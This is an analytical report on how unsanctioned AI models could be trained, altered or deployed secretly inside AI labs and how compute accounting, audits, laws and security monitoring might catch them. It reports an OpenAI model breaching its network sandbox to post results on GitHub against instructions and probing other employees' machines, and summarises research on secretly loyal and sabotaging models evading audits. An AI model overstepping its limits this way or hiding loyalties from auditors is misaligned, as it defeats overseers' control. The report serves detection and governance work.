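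The second case was at the Russian Federal Nuclear Center in Sarov, a closed city where scientists work on nuclear weapons. The centre confirmed in 2018 that the authorities had arrested two employees for using its supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency, according to Fox Business' *Russian nuke researchers arrested for illicit crypto-mining*. The supercomputer was supposed to stay offline. When the employees connected it to the internet, they set off a warning in the centre's security department, according to Morris (2018). The connection exposed them, and there is no sign that anyone had noticed the missing computer time.

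Two cases can't show how often this goes undetected, since undetected cases aren't reported. They also make detection look easier than it would be at an AI lab. A weapons institute has no legitimate reason to mine cryptocurrency, so anyone who saw the program would have known it was wrong. At a frontier lab, an unsanctioned training run uses the same software as the approved ones, so an operator could see it running and suspect nothing.

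### Accounting for every chip

Compute accounting can enable some of these observers to find the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a strict version, in which a data-centre operator adds up all the chip use that it has declared and someone has verified, then subtracts the total from what the chips could have done. If too little remains for a large training run, none took place. The same method would work inside a company if the records were complete, each job had a named purpose and an independent team did the comparison.

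A complete log covers every chip all the time, including chips that are idle, broken or serving customers. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and serving its products in 2025, so a log of research jobs alone would have left out about half the fleet. Small gaps matter too, because if OpenAI couldn't account for 1% of its December 2025 fleet for 100 days, those chips could have done a run of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The subtraction can't detect small runs. The 10^22 FLOP run would use about two millionths of the fleet's time over the same 100 days, and no total for a whole company is that accurate, so someone would have to read the record of the job itself.

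The named purpose connects a job to an approval. If engineers can label jobs "research" or "test 412", a reader learns who ran them but not whether anyone approved them. If each job must carry the number of an approved project, a reviewer can check that the project exists and that the job is about the size its approvers expected. The forty potential finders in the earlier example had all the records they needed, but comparing those records wasn't part of anyone's work.

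Reviewers need to be independent because the people who know the cluster best may be the ones hiding the run. A reviewer who reports to the head of the secret project can be told to stop, and an administrator who maintains the log may be able to change it without detection unless it is tamper-evident. An independent team also needs its own figure for total compute, which it could get from the cloud provider's count of rented machines or the data centre's power readings. The people running the secret project control neither source.

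Operation counts are hard to reconcile because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP on chips that performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra operations might be repeated calculations or something else. Chip-hours are easier to reconcile because each chip was either assigned to a job or not. But they don't show what the chip did, and experiments waste a lot of time on waiting, debugging and failed starts. A reviewer would need both measures.

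*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors from outside the company use compute accounting and random samples of logs to look for significant AI systems that they have not assessed. This is the most direct published proposal for finding a secret model through its use of chips. But the paper defines four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company, which is a weakness if the chief executive is hiding the model.

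### Proof of training

A log could list every job but label some falsely, for example by recording a job as training an approved model when it is training something else. Proof-of-training methods try to check this by repeating part of the training. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with the code and the order of the data. A verifier picks a stretch between two saved copies, repeats the training from the first copy and checks whether the result matches the second. If it does, the developer very probably did the training it described, at least on that stretch.

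*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies the idea to companies that pay a contractor to fine-tune a model, or train an existing model further. The contractor seals its records, and an auditor chooses which parts to replay. The replay requires the same versions of the model and data, as well as compatible chips and software, because different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently. The auditor also sees the inputs to the steps it replays, and hiding them would require additional proofs. The paper's tests injected attacks into controlled runs on public data, so the conditions differed considerably from those at a frontier lab, which has trade secrets and several kinds of chip.

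Replaying is also expensive at scale. Repeating 1% of the largest run in the table would cost $6 million to $12 million. A lab could afford that for its main model but probably not for every experiment, and without replaying, no one would notice the small sums spent on fine-tuning jobs.

The main limitation of proof of training is that it can check only declared runs. It can show that a known model came from the stated data and code, but it can help detect a secret run only as part of compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how to combine the two. The developer provides a verified receipt for every job in its data centres, without revealing the contents. Together, the receipts account for the data centres' full capacity and show that no job contributed to a run above some limit, so no capacity is left for an undeclared run of that size. The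 guarantee fails if the company has chips that the verifier doesn't know about, and it doesn't cover runs below the limit.

### The EU's notification rule

A law can also require someone to count the compute used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is treated as potentially posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. On the assumptions used above, a run of that size would cost $12 million to $24 million, which a large lab could fit into its ordinary research spending.

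It is unclear whether the rule reaches a model that the company never puts on the market. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the market in the EU, and unlike California's SB 53, it doesn't explicitly mention internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out arguments on both sides. The Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. The Act's definition of supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity could also cover a company's use of the model in its own business.

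However, one of the Act's recitals says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.

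*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* concludes that the Act could cover a model used internally, unless the model's only purpose is scientific research, and that the Act arguably does not cover work done before internal deployment. On that reading, a secret model would not trigger the duty during training. It might do so later if people in the company's European offices used it for business. A model used only to do AI research would be the hardest case to settle.

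Even where the duty applies, it falls on the company, and an engineer hiding a run won't tell the compliance department. The rule could still make discovery more likely, because a lab that must know when any of its models passes 10^25 FLOP needs an employee to add up the operations in every large run. That employee has a reason to ask about a run that isn't on the list.

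## Small training runs that alter an existing model

Altering an existing model takes so little computing that it would almost never reach a 10^25 FLOP threshold. The finished model already knows language, code and facts, so the training only has to change how it behaves or add to what it can do. The result is a private variant (case B) if a few people keep it to themselves, or a hidden change to the company's main model (case D) if everyone ends up using it. The training can be identical in both cases, but case D involves far more people because the altered model also has to get through the company's release process.

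### A private variant

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used about 60,000 artificial conversations to alter open models from the Qwen-2.5 family, the largest with 32 billion weights. If each conversation was 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), one pass through the data would take the largest model about 10^19 floating-point operations (FLOP), by the usual rule of six FLOP per weight for each token. A chip doing 10^15 FLOP per second would finish in about three hours.

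Frontier models are larger, but the cost stays low. A run of 10^22 FLOP, which costs $12,000 to $24,000 on the earlier assumptions, could train a model with 500 billion weights on about three billion tokens, roughly 50 times as much text as those 60,000 conversations.

Altering an existing model also takes few people. Lamerton and Roger's paper has two authors, who made and tested several altered models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) produced 56 altered versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with a team of 11. Both groups used models whose weights anyone can download, but small groups inside labs do similar work. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, as a test of the company's audits. The post names nine people, including the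 one who played the auditor.

One person could probably make a private variant if she already has permission to use the weights and a modest share of her team's chips. If she lacks permission for either, someone has to grant it, and that person will probably believe the project is ordinary research. Her teammates may believe this too, even if the variant behaves oddly, because safety researchers at labs deliberately train models that behave badly.

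The estimate of one person applies to changes in behaviour. Training a variant to be much better than the official model at something difficult may take new practice tasks, new scoring programs and weeks of reinforcement learning. That work would need several of the post-training staff described earlier.

### Making it the model everyone uses

Dave Banerjee, who researches secret loyalties, thinks it may be easy for an employee to alter a copy of a model but much harder to make that copy the company's main model. Changing the main model takes a lot of resources, he argues, so a company is unlikely to adopt a single team's version without broad agreement. He suggests that labs strengthen this check by having several teams contribute to each new main model, so that no one team controls the result.

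Labs differ in how they release models and don't publish the full procedure. A new version would probably go through most of these reviews:

- **Data review.** Engineers, or AI monitors that they run, search the training data for material that shouldn't be there.
- **Capability evaluation.** Evaluators measure what the model can do, including anything dangerous.
- **Alignment audit.** Evaluators look for hidden or unintended tendencies. Anthropic carried out such an audit before it released Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.
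- **Version comparison.** Research and product teams compare the new model with the one already in use.
- **Release decision.** Senior people approve or refuse deployment. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, name chief executives, chief scientists, responsible scaling officers and safety committees among those who hold this power.

The engineers responsible for releases, called release owners, then put the approved version into service. Altogether, a few dozen people might handle the model before the rest of the company uses it. Whoever made the hidden change doesn't have to tell any of them about it, as long as none of them notices it.

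Banerjee's argument works best against an outsider to this process, such as a researcher on another team who wants the company to switch to her model. It is weaker against the people who make the official model, because the company already expects to adopt what they produce.

In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, the host suggested that a lab's head of alignment would be in a great position to plant a secret loyalty. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, replied that he would normally think first of the post-training staff, whose final training runs give a model its personality and goals. He thought of the alignment staff as the ones who test for accidental faults.

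Davidson thinks a conspirator would ideally have help from both the post-training team and the testing team, but might manage without the testers. If the post-training staff can read the code for the tests, they can train the model to pass them. He therefore recommends separating the teams so that neither has access to the other's work. Neither he nor the host claimed to know exactly how labs organize these teams.

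Separating the teams makes a model's faults harder to fix, because the people fixing them need to know how the model failed. A lab could reduce this problem by giving the post-training team the results of some tests and keeping others entirely private. The safeguard also works only if the testers can find a hidden change, which is very difficult for some changes even when nobody has prepared the model to conceal them from the testers.

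### What makes a secret loyalty easy or hard to notice

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses the word "principal" for the actor whose interests a secretly loyal model advances. The principal could be a state, an executive at the company or anyone else with enough power to compromise the model.

Secret loyalties vary in two ways, which *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* calls activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of conditions in which the loyalty affects the model's behavior. Action breadth is how much the model chooses its own actions rather than carrying out one its trainer fixed in advance. A model that writes a set sentence when it sees a password is narrow in both respects, while one that looks for ways to help its principal in every conversation is broad in both.

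How often a secret loyalty activates largely determines how many employees have a chance to notice it. If it affects one conversation in ten, thousands of staff will come across it in their daily work, though they may not recognize it. If it affects one in ten million, perhaps nobody at the company ever will. But a loyalty that rarely activates is less useful to the principal, who benefits only when the right conditions occur.

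*AI Integrity* similarly grades hidden changes by sophistication. It considers systematic political bias the least worrying, because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. Models that misbehave when given a trigger phrase were already feasible when *AI Integrity* came out. The report judged that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for a principal across many situations, but might soon have them.

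### Catching a model that doesn't hide

The sabotage experiment at Anthropic is the closest published test of whether a lab's release process would catch case D. An automated agent used about 700 starting instructions to produce about 2,100 test transcripts. A human auditor, Sam Bowman, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He identified all three saboteurs and cleared the two harmless models, though with some doubts about those two. He put the chance that the saboteurs were working against Anthropic above 97% and said he would "try hard to block broad deployment".

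The automated agent caught only one of the three saboteur models by itself. It usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of them. Bowman found the other two models by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An audit may therefore depend on one person reading the right transcripts, even if it involves a whole team and a lot of software.

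Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. Some of them deleted data or stated their goal outright in their reasoning. The harmless models made the saboteurs harder to detect than usual because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If the harmless models had behaved as well as the released ones, the saboteurs' scores would have revealed which models they were.

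### Catching a model that does hide

Auditors do much worse when a model won't admit to its behaviour. Each model in *AuditBench* has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret geopolitical loyalty, and Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor could talk to each model and make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs, rising to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second AI model to write more varied prompts.

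Results varied a lot between behaviours. Using ordinary conversation, the auditor found an animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. Results also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group but gave little advantage on the hardest. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer models may do better. An earlier auditing agent at Anthropic uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

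Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen models of three sizes, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, toward a harder target, loyalty to one politician. The models encouraged users to act on their extreme views when doing so would help the politician. Otherwise they were meant to behave normally.

The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it was meant to. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations with users who lacked the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. On ordinary conversations, the altered models' next-token predictions barely differed from the originals', so a team comparing the two versions on everyday work would probably have noticed no difference.

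The researchers then gave auditors increasing amounts of information. The least informed knew only that models can have hidden objectives. Others knew that the model might have a secret loyalty, and some also knew the condition that activated it. None of these auditors found the loyalty with any of five standard methods, in about 3,150 attempts across seven altered models. When auditors knew which politician to ask about, the highest success rate was 17%, achieved by questioning the 7-billion-weight model directly.

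Lamerton and Roger based their methods partly on an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to find those objectives. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions in that experiment either, but that examining a model's internal workings could recover the objectives.

A lab's own evaluators can use methods that examine a model's internal workings, because they have the weights. Lamerton and Roger tested only methods that work through conversation, so their results are better evidence of what an outside auditor would miss. In *AuditBench*, however, tools that examined internal workings helped with only some models, and the best results came from better conversations. Pistillo and colleagues also report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish released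 models from some that researchers had deliberately misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus.

The largest Qwen model in these experiments is a small fraction of the size of a frontier model, and nobody knows whether a loyalty becomes easier or harder to find as models grow. The Qwen loyalty was also unreliable. Even when an automated auditor was given both the politician and the condition, the three main models showed the loyalty in only 40% to 50% of the test conversations. An unaltered 1.5-billion-weight model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of those conversations. Some attempts to detect the loyalty may therefore have failed because it wasn't active, and a loyalty that often fails to appear is less useful to its principal.

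### Searching for the principal

Since auditors did better when they knew the principal, a lab could test for loyalty to everyone who might plausibly want it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that this is practical, because its list of about 25 high-priority principals is short and a loyal model would probably misbehave in fairly predictable ways. Lamerton and Roger are less optimistic, because auditors must also guess the condition that activates the loyalty.

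Suppose auditors consider 100 possible conditions and run 20 tests for each combination of principal and condition. Testing 25 principals would take 50,000 conversations, about 24 times as many as the sabotage audit produced. Adding insiders could bring the list to 2,000 principals, which would take four million conversations. Software could run them all, but the sabotage audit succeeded because a person read the transcripts. A lab would need to choose carefully which principals to test or have much better automated auditors.

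Checking the training data worked better in the Qwen experiments. An AI monitor read 100 random samples from each dataset and rated how concerning each one was. When one sample in eight was harmful, the monitor gave seven samples the highest rating, and five of them were harmful. When only about one in 32 was harmful, it gave three samples the highest rating, and one of them was harmful. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged sample would be enough to start an investigation, but they warn that more sophisticated attacks might escape this check.

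In case D, a data reviewer might find the alteration without having to guess the principal, but only if they see the data that the model actually trained on. If the review covers only the datasets that the post-training team submits, someone on that team could leave one out. Compute accounting could help by showing a training job with no reviewed dataset attached.

### The count for cases B and D

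The table shows what each group would probably know if one member of the post-training staff made the change.

| Group | Case B: private variant | Case D: hidden change to the main model |
|---|---|---|
| The person who makes the change | Knows | Knows |
| Others on the same team | May see a small job that looks like research | Work on the model and may miss the change |
| Data reviewers | Probably never see the data | Could find it if they see all the data |
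| Evaluators and alignment auditors | Not involved | Test the model and may miss the change |
| Teams that compare versions | Not involved | Likely to miss a narrow change |
| Release owners and senior approvers | Not involved | Approve what they believe is the official model |
| Everyone else | Don't use the variant | Use the altered model |

In case B, only one person must know, or perhaps two or three if that person needs someone else's access or skills. No release review would catch the variant, because nobody proposes to release it. The people most likely to find it are those who read the records of individual jobs.

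For case D, one to three people in post-training might be enough. The few dozen who test, compare and approve the model would be misled helpers. This is a guess based on small models, and it assumes the change is narrow. For a broad loyalty, the conspirators would probably need to see the auditors' tests or have an accomplice on the audit team. A chief executive who wants the change but can't train models needs at least one person who can, unless AI does the work.

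Separating the teams helps most against a broad loyalty, which ordinary testing has a reasonable chance of revealing, and less against a narrow one. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing with the five standard methods before they knew which politician to ask about, and rarely succeeded afterward. Keeping their tests private would not have told them whom to ask about.

The number of people who know in case D can also grow long after release. Labs keep training their models, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that later training may remove a loyalty. Whoever planted it might have to make the change again, which would give colleagues another chance to notice. Davidson adds that a company can't predict what its employees or customers will test for, and records of the training data may survive. He says someone might invent a better test five years later and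 use it on a stored copy of the old weights.

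## Running a model secretly inside the company

In case C, someone secretly runs an existing model without training a new one. The model could be the company's newest, a version without the usual safeguards, or an old one still in storage. A training run finishes after days or months, but a deployment occupies chips for as long as anyone uses the model. Each user is also one more person who knows about the deployment.

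### What a deployment needs

Someone first has to copy the weights from storage to the machines that will run them. Security staff normally decide which accounts can read the weights, and the storage system can record every read. Many researchers and engineers probably already have read access, because they need it to test or improve a model. Anyone else has to request it, and whoever approves the request will want a reason.

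The model then needs chips to answer users' requests, and infrastructure staff assign these through the scheduler. Other engineers write the software that splits a model across several chips and handles many requests together, and they don't need to know about every model that runs on it. But a deployment appears in the scheduler's records week after week, and someone has to restart it when a machine fails.

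Users also need access to the model. The company's systems check each account against an access list, and whoever administers the list can see the names on it. Permission to change such lists is sensitive. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company's staff use Claude Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, but the model has no permission to manage access controls.

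Serving software usually records who sent each request, when, and how much text the model produced. Infrastructure staff use these records to plan capacity, and safety staff may use them to check on internal agents. Anyone who reads the records can find a secret model if its requests are included. If they are missing, a reviewer who compares the serving records with the scheduler's records will find chips that are busy with no recorded user.

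For a small deployment, one engineer who already has access to the weights and some chips could do all of this. Only that engineer and perhaps the users must know. Even the users could be misled, because someone given access to an "early research version" has little reason to doubt that the company approved it. A chief executive who can't set up the model personally needs at least one engineer, who may also believe the request is authorized.

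### A few users or thousands of agents

The number of chips depends first on memory, because a model's weights have to fit on the chips that run it. A model with two trillion weights, at one byte each, would need 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the weights and nothing else. Four servers with eight chips each would leave 560 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

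Suppose also that one copy of the model on those 32 chips can handle 64 requests at once, and that an agent working continuously counts as one request. The table uses the earlier figures of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and 1.1 kilowatts per chip.

| Requests or agents at once | H100s | Value of chip time per day | Power | Share of OpenAI's fleet, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 64 | 32 | $1,150–2,300 | 35 kW | 0.002% |
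| 1,000 | 512 | $18,000–37,000 | 0.6 MW | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | About 5,000 | $180,000–360,000 | 5.5 MW | 0.3% |

The weakest assumption is that each copy can handle 64 requests at once. Agents on long tasks accumulate a lot of text, which takes up memory. 10,000 agents would need 20,000 chips if each copy could handle only 16 requests, and about 1,300 if it could handle 256.

A small deployment costs little per day, but the cost adds up. After about ten days, its chip time is worth as much as the 10^22 FLOP run that could alter a large model, and after a year it is worth $420,000 to $840,000. The deployment also becomes easier to notice over time. In the earlier example of a team with a quota of 500 chips, 32 extra chips might go unnoticed on a single day. Over three months, the daily variation mostly averages out, while the team's average use remains 32 chips higher.

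Running ten thousand agents would take ten times that team's whole quota, so senior managers and capacity planners would be involved, as they are in a large training run. Engineers would also have to maintain more than 150 copies of the model. Perhaps 10 to 30 people would help with the deployment or notice it, but this is a guess. Most of them could believe it was an approved project.

If the agents write code or run experiments, they use repositories, accounts and machines that other teams maintain, so colleagues may notice the agents' work before they notice the chips. Three people asking questions of a model that runs on four servers would leave few traces in these shared systems.

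### How companies approve internal use

Until recently, a company's rules for approving internal use of a model could be very loose. In the system card for Mythos Preview, its public report on the model, Anthropic says it used to allow internal use as soon as someone judged a version ready based on tests run during training.

Anthropic added the 24-hour review mentioned earlier because of Mythos Preview's capabilities. During the review, the company kept the first usable version out of its internal agent tools and let only a small testing group use it. A team from alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. For example, they ran the model on a week's worth of real requests from Anthropic's internal coding agents, and security specialists tested whether it would steal weights or cryptographic keys. The team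 combined its findings into one recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the restriction.

The system card gives no headcount. Three departments, a testing group and research leadership were involved, so a reasonable guess is that 20 to 50 people took part in the review or used the model during it. Nothing in Anthropic's description of this step requires a decision by the board.

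The assessments found no evidence that the model had coherent goals of its own that conflicted with Anthropic's. But Anthropic says the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, when it was monitoring wider internal use. It recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. The behaviours appeared late partly because a small group of testers uses a model in fewer ways than a whole company does. For the same reason, the few users of a secretly deployed model would learn less about its faults than the company knows about its official models.

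Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models. It could catch an unapproved new model if the person trying to introduce it needed the company's ordinary agent tools. It offers much less protection against a secret copy of a model that has already passed, because the review examines what a model might do, not who is running it.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) gives an example of approval being withdrawn. It describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A limited group of staff was using the model under monitoring when it began to evade restrictions.

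In one test, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that restricted its access to the outside world, then submitted its results on GitHub.

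OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. An internal model can therefore reveal its work to outsiders even when every employee keeps quiet.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents of this kind. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that can stop a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored the user's other machines and tried but failed to get into other employees' machines. Agents in a secret deployment could do the same, and a colleague who saw an unfamiliar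 agent trying to log in would probably ask whose it was.

OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before it published its account. The company writes that "we" paused and restored access, and doesn't name any committee or official who made those decisions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whose approval the model needed, or who would have been bypassed if someone had kept running it during the pause.

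In an April 2025 primer on internal deployment from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues proposed making this responsibility explicit. They recommended that each company write an internal usage policy setting out who may use its most advanced systems and under what conditions, with levels of access based on need and possibly security clearance. An Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions and enforce the policy through technical monitoring and human review. Before deployment, the company would also prepare a system card for cleared staff and selected government agencies.

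The proposal is partly based on rules in industries that handle biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which already limit who inside an organization may have access to dangerous materials. At an AI company, the proposed oversight body would give staff a place to check whether someone had approved a model. It would also add several people whom anyone running a secret model would have to deceive. But it would be of little use if the staff who run deployments didn't tell it about them, which has happened to oversight bodies before.

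### The India test and the launch of ChatGPT

Microsoft says it and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. The board reviewed GPT-4, but Microsoft tested an early version of the model on users in India in 2022 without the board's review.

The test became public in June 2024, when the New York Times reported Daniel Kokotajlo's account of it (Roose, 2024). Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version more widely.

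Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied this, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he told the Times that "after more research" the company had found that Bing did run a small trial that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand and said the board approved it later. The NZ Herald's reprint still carries the original denial.

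The exact dates of the trial aren't public. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models. Fortune (2023) traced the strange behaviour to a complaint that a user posted on Microsoft's forum on 23 November 2022. So GPT-4 may have entered a programme that had already been running for well over a year. If so, many of the people working on it would have had no particular reason to wonder whether the new model needed its own approval.

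The New Yorker returned to the case in April 2026. According to a summary in Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, OpenAI had advised against the test, so somebody there must have known of the plan beforehand. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it. The summary also says that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the deployment at the time, so Altman may have said nothing because he didn't know. Madhyamam places Microsoft's confirmation after the New Yorker's article, but the Times had already published that confirmation in 2024.

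This test only partly resembles case C because it was run on the public. An internal deployment has no outside users who might complain, and without them the safety board might have taken longer to find out. In 2024, Microsoft issued a false denial about a test that its staff had run two years earlier, and later reversed it. Its records were evidently good enough to settle the question, but nobody had looked at them carefully before the spokesman answered.

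The second case is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, who was on the company's board at the time, said on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that the board had not known in advance and had learned of the launch on Twitter. Altman said soon afterwards that he disagreed with her recollection of events.

If Toner is right, the staff who built ChatGPT and prepared the launch knew more about it than the directors who oversaw the chief executive. ChatGPT would have been an unsanctioned model only if OpenAI's rules required the board to approve such a launch, and there is no public evidence that they did. In the India case, by contrast, a body was responsible for reviewing new models first, and Microsoft has admitted that the review didn't happen.

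Neither case required much secrecy. Dozens of people may have known about the India test, and probably more knew about ChatGPT, but each of them could assume that someone else had told the people entitled to know. Having many people know about a model is therefore weak protection if none of them has the job of telling the oversight body, and one engineer with that job may protect better than fifty without it.

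### Outsiders who have to be told

The law now gives companies a reason to assign that job. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must send summaries of these assessments to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule, as Delaney and colleagues explain. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty but takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

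Companies that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must describe to the EU's AI Office how they use a model, including whether they use it to develop or evaluate other models. Signing is voluntary. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, and it is less clear how far the Act covers internal use.

These duties bind the company, but they don't automatically bring a secret model to a regulator's attention. An employee has to write the summary, and can describe only the deployments that other staff have disclosed. If someone hides a model from this employee, the state receives an incomplete summary that the employee believes to be true. A chief executive hiding a model would have to let this happen every three months, and the employee might eventually ask a question that is hard to answer.

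Companies also have a lot of freedom over what the summaries contain. Delaney and colleagues suggest a standard that would focus on internal systems riskier than the company's released models, such as a more capable new model or an old one with fewer safeguards. If such a system undermined the company's earlier argument that its internal use was safe, the company would have to file a new report within 14 days. But a secret copy of a released model, with the same safeguards and abilities, would probably fall outside the standard even if five people used it for something the company had forbidden.

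*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed list of questions. The questions cover any model that does sensitive work inside a lab, such as AI research or the maintenance of core systems, even if customers can use it too. Companies would report, among other things, roughly how many employees have access, how senior those employees are, which uses the company prohibits, and what share of its internal serving capacity goes to these models. They would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, and could limit the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

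Two choices in this proposal make it less useful for finding secret models. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments were active at one time and how long each had been running, but gave these questions lower priority. Their four top-priority disclosures also omit the number of people with access. This order is sensible for their main concern, which is whether known models are safe. A regulator looking for an unknown model would want the number of active deployments first, because it can compare that number with the scheduler's records.

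The proposal could still help indirectly. Charnock and colleagues expect much of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to build and reconcile an inventory of its internal models. Staff who do this have to ask who is responsible for each running model, and they would find no good answer for a secret one. But companies don't have to adopt the proposal, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify what a company reports.

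Outside evaluators can check some of what a company runs internally. SB 53 doesn't directly require such evaluators, but companies have let some in voluntarily. In 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across companies. They also report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. But if a company decides which models evaluators see, the evaluators can't know whether it has another one.

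An evaluator who works inside the company would have a better chance of detecting a secretly run model. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to having them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Both commitments are public but not legally binding.

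On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. As of early October, both commitments were only weeks old, and no embedded evaluator or accord auditor seemed to have published findings.

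How well evaluators can detect a secret model will depend on what they are allowed to look at. An evaluator who receives only a model and a list of questions would probably miss a deployment on four servers, but one who can read the scheduler's records and the list of approved models, and ask any engineer what a job is for, could find it in an afternoon.

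## What security teams see and when they see it

A lab's security staff can read many of the records an outside evaluator would ask for, including logins, network traffic and reads of the model weights. But most records are stored without anyone looking at them. Some trigger an alert, and whoever reads it may still misjudge what happened. A security team can therefore have evidence of a secret model for months without knowing it exists.

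### From a record to an understanding

Suppose a researcher copies a model's weights to one of her team's machines at two in the morning. The storage system records the copy, a rule about large copies at night triggers an alert, and an analyst opens it later that morning. The researcher explains that she is preparing an evaluation, which people in her job often do, so the analyst closes the alert. The monitoring worked as intended, but the company still doesn't know that nobody approved what she plans to do with the model. The analyst would have to check the list of approved projects to find that out, and another department may keep that list.

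| Step | What has happened | Staff responsible | What they know about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A system wrote an entry | Platform engineers who maintain the logs | Usually nothing |
| Alert | A rule or automated monitor flagged the entry | Detection engineers who write the rules | Usually nothing |
| Read | A person opened the alert | Analysts or researchers who review alerts | Something happened |
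| Understood | Someone connected the event to a missing approval | Incident investigators, with help from managers | The model is unsanctioned |

Someone who could check a record or open an alert, but hasn't, is only a potential finder. An analyst who opens the alert becomes an observer, but if she accepts a false explanation for it, she has a reason to ignore the next alert about the same project.

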